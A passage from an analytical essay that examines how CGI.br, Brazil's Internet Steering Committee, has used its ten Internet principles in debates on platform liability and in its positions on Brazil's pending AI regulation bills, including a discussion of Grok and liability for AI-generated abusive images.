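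The two principles are compatible if the older one is read narrowly, because the new duty concerns what a platform itself designed. But the resolution does not cite the Decalogue or explain how the two lists relate. It also does not settle whether a platform must repair harm even when it took every reasonable precaution.

CGI.br's principles are not law, but a statute and the decrees take an approach similar to CGI.br's typology. Article 39 of Brazil's 2025 law protecting children online adjusts companies' duties to how much they interfere with content, and CGI.br has advised the ANPD on that article.

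On 17 September 2026, CGI.br issued 46 guidelines for regulating social media, which set parameters for responsibility and transparency, according to Brasil de Fato's *Comitê Gestor da Internet publica diretriz para regular redes sociais* (2026). In December it called for "general and robust" regulation. Its coordinator, Renata Mielli, said in Jeronymo's *Comitê Gestor da Internet no Brasil* (2026) that the lack of a comprehensive law had left a gap for the STF and the electoral court to fill. The committee also wants an investigation into whether platforms treated candidates unequally in the 2026 elections.

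An earlier bill in Congress, PL 2630/2020, would have made platforms liable for promoted content and, during periods of imminent risk, for failing in a duty of care. ARTIGO 19 attributes the bill's collapse partly to intense lobbying by large technology companies. President Lula has promised to take up platform regulation again, according to Diário do Nordeste's *O que está em jogo no avanço das regras para big techs* (2026).

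### Did CGI.br abandon the seventh principle?

There is a good case that CGI.br changed its position on platform liability. Its brochure on the Marco Civil bill had treated protection for hosting and publishing services as a guarantee of the non-liability principle, and its first note on the STF case used that principle to defend the full text of Article 19. By 2026 CGI.br was welcoming decrees that implemented a ruling it had argued against. Its principles for social media replaced non-liability with a duty to prevent and repair harm.

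But the 2009 wording supports the opposite view, since CGI.br has never proposed making a broadband company or a backbone operator liable for a user's post. The typology protects those companies more clearly than the earlier notes did. The committee still lists the Decalogue first among the documents behind its position on the decrees, and asks for regulation compatible with it.

The evidence suggests that CGI.br narrowed its interpretation of the principle rather than abandoning it. At least for social networks, it gave up its own broad interpretation and kept the part that the drafters wrote. Its position is still broader than the literal text, because it would require a court order before an e-mail service or another application with little influence over content could be liable, and those services are not simply means of access and transport. Its test is now how far a provider interferes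 with what people see, a criterion the Decalogue does not mention.

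## What the principles are used to argue about AI regulation

In the AI debate, CGI.br has used the ten principles mainly to argue about who should take part in regulation. Its notes on the main AI bill, which deal with what the rules should require, do not cite the principles, although some of them would support its proposals.

### Where the two bills stand

Two linked AI bills are before Congress. The AI bill (PL 2338/2023) would ban some uses of AI and impose duties on others according to their risk. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The federal government's governance bill (PL 6237/2025) sets out which bodies would regulate AI. The government introduced it separately because Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose certain laws on the organisation of the executive, and a court could strike down such provisions if they originated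 in Congress.

The Chamber keeps delaying its vote on the AI bill. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026), and the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). By July the vote had been postponed until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October deputies were still discussing the bill, which had 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

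On 19 November the governance bill was still waiting for a vote, and the government had made it a priority for the end of the year, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026). There is no sign of a vote since. In early December the Chamber passed a separate bill on competition, which would stop big technology platforms from favouring their own products, according to Vilanova's *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (2026).

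### Who would regulate AI

In a technical note approved on 23 January 2026, CGI.br (2026) compared the two bills' plans for regulating AI. Both bills would create a national system (SIA) in which existing regulators keep control of AI in their own fields, but they differ over who would lead it.

| | AI bill | Governance bill |
|---|---|---|
| Highest authority | The data protection agency, ANPD | The Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA), made up of the ANPD and five ministries |
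| ANPD's regulatory tasks | Issue general rules and regulate activities that have no regulator of their own | Much the same |
| Sector regulators | Regulate AI in their own fields | Same |
| Advisory bodies | CRIA, for civil society, business and people affected by AI; CECIA, for experts and scientists | Same, though CRIA's full name differs |

Under the governance bill, the ANPD would answer to a council on which ministries outnumbered it. Neither bill would give CRIA or CECIA the power to make decisions. They could supply material for AI policy, suggest actions, hold events, inform the public and give technical advice.

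CGI.br welcomed this structure as diverse and collaborative. It supported this view by quoting the second principle, on democratic governance, and the tenth, on the legal environment.

The second principle fits reasonably well, since CRIA would bring in people from outside government. But the principle could also support the criticism, which CGI.br did not make, that the most powerful body in the governance bill would consist entirely of government bodies and everyone else could only advise it. The committee did not choose between the two bills in January, although its other notes on the AI bill welcome the ANPD as coordinator.

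The tenth principle is a worse fit because it is about people being able to collaborate on the Internet, whereas the bills provide for regulators to cooperate with one another. Both contexts use the word "collaboration", but a law could achieve either kind without the other.

### The request for a seat on CRIA

CGI.br then asked for a seat on CRIA. It argued first that AI depends on the Internet, which developers use to train models, collect data and reach users. It also compared CRIA's five tasks with its own work. Cetic.br, a NIC.br research centre, produces statistics on AI use, and NIC.br runs an AI observatory that is part of the federal government's AI plan. The committee also holds an annual Internet forum and offers courses that already cover AI. It added that the law already gives it a seat on the national data protection council.

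AI's dependence on the Internet does not by itself justify giving CGI.br a seat on CRIA. AI also depends on electricity, and nobody would put a power company on CRIA for that reason. Many of the hardest questions in the AI bill have little to do with running the Internet. For example, CGI.br wants the law to treat automated credit scoring as high-risk, and cites a credit bureau that sorted people into groups such as "envelhecendo na periferia" (ageing on the urban outskirts). Expertise in domain names and traffic exchange is not much help in deciding whether such a score is fair.

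CGI.br's existing work is a much better argument for giving it a seat on CRIA. It measures how Brazilians use AI, so it has useful information for regulators even though its founding decree is about the Internet. Because CRIA would only advise, a seat would not give CGI.br power over a subject outside its remit. Advising on AI is a fairly small step from governing the Internet, and the Decalogue isn't really needed to justify it.

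A practical difficulty is that CRIA is meant to represent civil society, business and affected people, while CGI.br also has government members. CGI.br did not explain whom its representative would speak for when its members disagreed, as they did over the AI bill that same day.

### Disagreement among the members

The meeting's minutes, CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 23 de janeiro de 2026* (2026), record no objection to the seat itself. Members mostly discussed how prominently to ask for it. They disagreed over a second, longer note that proposed changes to the AI bill.

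The committee's advisers wanted to publish quickly because they expected a vote in February. Henrique Faulhaber, a business member, opposed going into so much detail. He noted that nobody had seen the rapporteur's text and that the committee's own AI working group had hardly met in the past year. Renata Mielli, the coordinator, replied that the full committee had been discussing the bill for a year and that the proposed changes were limited.

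She later held the note back because of disagreements over particular passages. According to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 27 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026), Faulhaber wanted three changes:

- Article 13 of the bill, which bans the most dangerous systems, should cover only their "operational" use and leave developers free to build them.
- The note should keep the bill's exceptions for live facial recognition.
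- It should not ask for the removal of Article 77, which keeps content moderation out of the bill.

Bia Barbosa, a civil-society member, said opponents of AI regulation were also pressing for the first change in Congress. Bianca Kremer, also from civil society, objected that the bill did not define "operational". Faulhaber accepted the deletion of the facial recognition exceptions, and the committee approved the note without his other two changes.

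Cristiano Flôres, another business member, had asked in January for the note to cover more, including copyright. The other main member urging caution was Demi Getschko, who holds the seat for an Internet expert. The dispute was therefore not simply between business and everyone else. The Decalogue appeared only in the note on the governance bill, where members broadly agreed, and not in the one they had argued over for a month.

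### A precedent for action, or for restraint?

CGI.br also uses the Decalogue as evidence of its own record. In its January technical note, it presents the principles as a basis for the Marco Civil, then cites its privacy seminars, which hosted early discussions of Brazil's data protection law, and its work on the 2025 law protecting children online. CGI.br implies that an open process helped Brazil write good laws on digital rights before and could do so again for AI.

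Civil-society groups make a similar case. Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy group, told the committee in January that the Marco Civil and the data protection law were foundations for the AI bill. The minutes do not record him citing the Decalogue, so his argument is better evidence of the Marco Civil's influence than of the Decalogue's. Percival Henriques, a civil-society member, thought the bill could become an international model, distinct from the approaches of the United States and China.

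Participants at two international meetings in São Paulo argued more directly for open processes. At NETmundial in April 2014, governments, companies, civil society and technical experts agreed in a non-binding statement that Internet governance should be open, transparent, accountable and inclusive. Ten years later, participants at NETmundial+10 extended that approach to digital policy in general and produced guidelines for running open processes.

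These ideas closely resemble the Decalogue's second principle. The 2024 guidelines would also have connected CGI.br's request for a seat to AI better than the principle, which mentions only the Internet, but the committee did not cite them in that request. Like the second principle, the guidelines concern how to make decisions and offer little help with which AI systems to ban.

In January, CGI.br applied the same idea to the AI bill, asking the Chamber in its *Nota Pública sobre o atual debate em torno da regulação* (2026) to leave adequate time between the rapporteur's text and the final vote. The request is consistent with the second principle, but CGI.br cited its founding decree and Article 24 of the Marco Civil instead. The long delay since then doesn't necessarily meet the request, which depends on how long people have to read the final text before the vote.

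The Marco Civil is a less encouraging precedent than its admirers suggest. Its online consultation shaped the bill, but Congress then delayed it until the Snowden disclosures made it urgent. In January 2026 Juliana Oms, one of CGI.br's advisers, thought a scandal over the AI assistant Grok might make the AI bill similarly urgent, but ten months later deputies had still not voted on it.

Getschko drew the opposite lesson from the same history. He argued that CGI.br had built its reputation on decisions of principle, and that people had always praised the Decalogue for its moderation. He said the Decalogue came 20 years after the Internet was in wide use in Brazil, so the committee should not rush into technical detail on AI. The 20 years are an exaggeration, since CGI.br was only 14 years old when it adopted the Decalogue in 2009, but the drafters had much more experience of the Internet than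 anyone now has of generative AI.

On this view, the AI bill departs from the tradition it is presented as continuing. The Decalogue directs action at people who break the law rather than at the network, whereas the bill bans certain systems and imposes duties on developers before anyone has suffered harm. Getschko wanted more attention to individuals who commit crimes with AI. In February he warned against laws that would block innovation, although he said he did not disagree with the principles behind Article 13.

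The objection is partly persuasive, particularly against detailed rules for technology that changes every few months. But waiting has drawbacks too. The March note cites a count of 495 active facial recognition projects in Brazilian policing, which could be monitoring about 87 million people. And the Marco Civil imposed detailed duties on telecoms companies before they had broken any neutrality rule, so it was not purely a law of restraint.

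A more basic doubt is whether Internet principles suit AI. At the end of the February discussion, Faulhaber suggested that CGI.br give priority to principles for regulating the use of AI. Mielli agreed, saying that the idea of an AI decalogue had come up in 2024 but other work had taken priority, and she proposed taking it up again. Their interest in a second list suggests that they do not think the first one already covers AI.

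Some deputies have tried to extend Internet law directly to AI. A Chamber committee approved PL 6706/25, which would amend the Marco Civil to extend its data rules to data used by AI systems, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. That might work for data, where AI raises problems similar to the Internet's, but it would not settle questions such as when police may use facial recognition.

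### Proposals that agree with the principles without citing them

CGI.br's two notes on the content of the AI bill do not mention the Decalogue. *Nota Pública sobre PL 2.338/2023 e regulação de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial* (November 2025) cites the 2003 decree and a 2024 resolution that made AI one of the committee's priorities. The technical note of March 2026 cites the decree and Article 24 of the Marco Civil. The comparisons that follow are therefore inferences from the wording, not arguments that CGI.br made.

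Live facial recognition is the easiest issue to connect to the principles. The AI bill bans real-time remote biometric identification in public places, but makes exceptions for criminal investigations, missing people, crimes in progress and fugitives. In March CGI.br argued that these exceptions would undo the ban. A camera can only spot a missing person by scanning everyone who walks past, and it can only catch a crime in progress if it is already running. In Buenos Aires, a system meant to find about 40,000 fugitives was used to obtain personal information on about 10 million people.

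The committee proposed deleting the exceptions, but its text would let regulators create new ones for policing and missing-person cases. These would need a specific law, a public hearing and safeguards such as human review. The proposal therefore mostly changes who would write the exceptions and under what conditions.

The Decalogue's first principle, on privacy and human rights, supports strict limits on police use of cameras to scan crowds. It does not settle whether finding a kidnapped child justifies such a scan, because both sides can appeal to human rights. The principle also concerns the use of the Internet, so a police camera on a private network is at best a marginal case.

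Lighter duties for small firms fit the fifth principle, which promotes innovation. CGI.br supports simpler rules for small companies, start-ups and research institutions, even when their systems are high-risk. But it would require every developer to make a preliminary assessment of its system's risk, which the bill leaves optional. It argues that a company cannot know which duties apply until it has assessed the risk. Regulators could simplify the assessment for small firms, so the cost should be modest. Someone who reads the fifth principle as a warning against new burdens could oppose this requirement, and could cite the same principle in support of Faulhaber's narrower version of Article 13.

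Article 77 would leave AI systems that moderate content to a separate law. CGI.br wants to delete it because such systems can harm free expression and, in its view, a general AI law should not stop regulators from dealing with them. Faulhaber thought a platform law was the better place to regulate them. This disagreement is harder to judge because the first principle could support either position. An automated filter can wrongly delete lawful posts, but a regulator with power over filters could press companies to delete posts the government dislikes. CGI.br partly met Faulhaber's concern by asking for coordination with the Marco Civil and any future platform law.

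In November CGI.br argued that AI technologies "não são neutras" (are not neutral) because people make them, and that the law should help to expose bias and discrimination. This is unrelated to the Decalogue's principle of network neutrality, though readers could easily confuse the two. Network neutrality requires a broadband company to carry data from a biased recruitment system on the same terms as data from a fair one, which does not make the biased system any fairer. The principle would matter to AI if, for example, a telecoms company slowed down a rival's chatbot. The March note uses "neutral" in a third sense when it calls for "technologically neutral" legislation, meaning a law that can also cover future technology.

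### Is an image generator a "means"?

The March note's most difficult example is Grok, the AI assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. Critics accused it of generating large numbers of abusive images of women, children and teenagers without consent. Among other things, the bill bans systems built "com o propósito de" (for the purpose of) producing child sexual abuse material. CGI.br pointed out that xAI did not design Grok for that purpose, so the ban would not cover it.

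The bill requires developers to take measures against such uses, but the committee thought this was too weak. It proposed letting the regulator classify a system as an excessive risk and ban it if the regulator's proceedings proved that the developer had repeatedly failed to take these measures. It also wanted this part of the bill, which protects only children and teenagers, to cover sexual images of anyone who had not consented.

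Suppose a student uploads a classmate's photo to an image generator, asks for a nude version and posts the result on a social network. Under the Decalogue's seventh principle, the student is clearly responsible and the broadband company is a means of transport. The social network raises the questions about ranking and liability that the STF has tried to answer. The company that runs the generator differs from all three.

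On the narrow reading, the company's image generator is not a "means of access and transport", because it neither connects people to the Internet nor carries data between them. The wide reading, under which CGI.br once extended protection to services that host other people's posts, doesn't clearly help it either. The student supplied the photo and the request, but the company's system made the new image, so it is hard to describe that image as entirely someone else's content.

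The best defence of the company is that a generator is a tool, like a camera or photo-editing software, and that the person who uses it should be responsible for the result. This is close to Getschko's point about individuals. Mielli replied to him in January that the committee's proposals targeted users' misuse of AI and not the technology itself. That description doesn't fit the Grok proposal very well, because the proposed penalty would fall on the developer's system.

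The comparison with a camera fails when the company runs the generator on its own computers, because its system processes every request and can refuse some, while a camera maker has no part in the photographs people take. CGI.br blamed Grok's permissive design and noted that Grok's website advertised "unfiltered answers". A company that makes such choices and keeps them after repeated complaints seems to be one of those ultimately responsible, alongside the user.

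Responsibility is less clear when a developer publishes a model that people can download and run themselves. The developer may have trained the model carelessly, but cannot refuse a particular request or fix every copy. The seventh principle would not protect the developer, which is not a means of access and transport, but the user has much more control over how the model is used after its release.

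Even for a company like xAI, the principle does not specify a penalty. Any action must preserve freedom, privacy and human rights, and banning a whole assistant would affect people who use it lawfully. Ordering the company to disable image editing might be enough. CGI.br's wording permits a ban without requiring one, which seems sensible, but it gives the regulator no criteria for deciding.
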